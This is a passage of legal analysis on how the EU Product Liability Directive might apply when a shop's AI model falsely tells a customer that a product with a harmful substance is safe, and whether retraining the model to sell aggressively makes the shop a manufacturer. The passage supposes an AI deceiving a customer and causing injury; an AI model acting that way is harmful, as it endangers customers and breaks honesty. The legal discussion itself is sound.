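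A different law would apply if the lie led to an injury. Suppose the model had information that a product contained a harmful substance but told the customer it was safe. An injured customer could bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive, possibly against the model's developer. The shop could also count as a manufacturer if it had substantially modified the model, for example by retraining it to sell more aggressively. A defendant might respond that the directive does not treat information as a product, and that the customer is complaining about a false sentence. The customer could answer that the defective product is the software that produced the sentence. The directive's text does not clearly settle this dispute.
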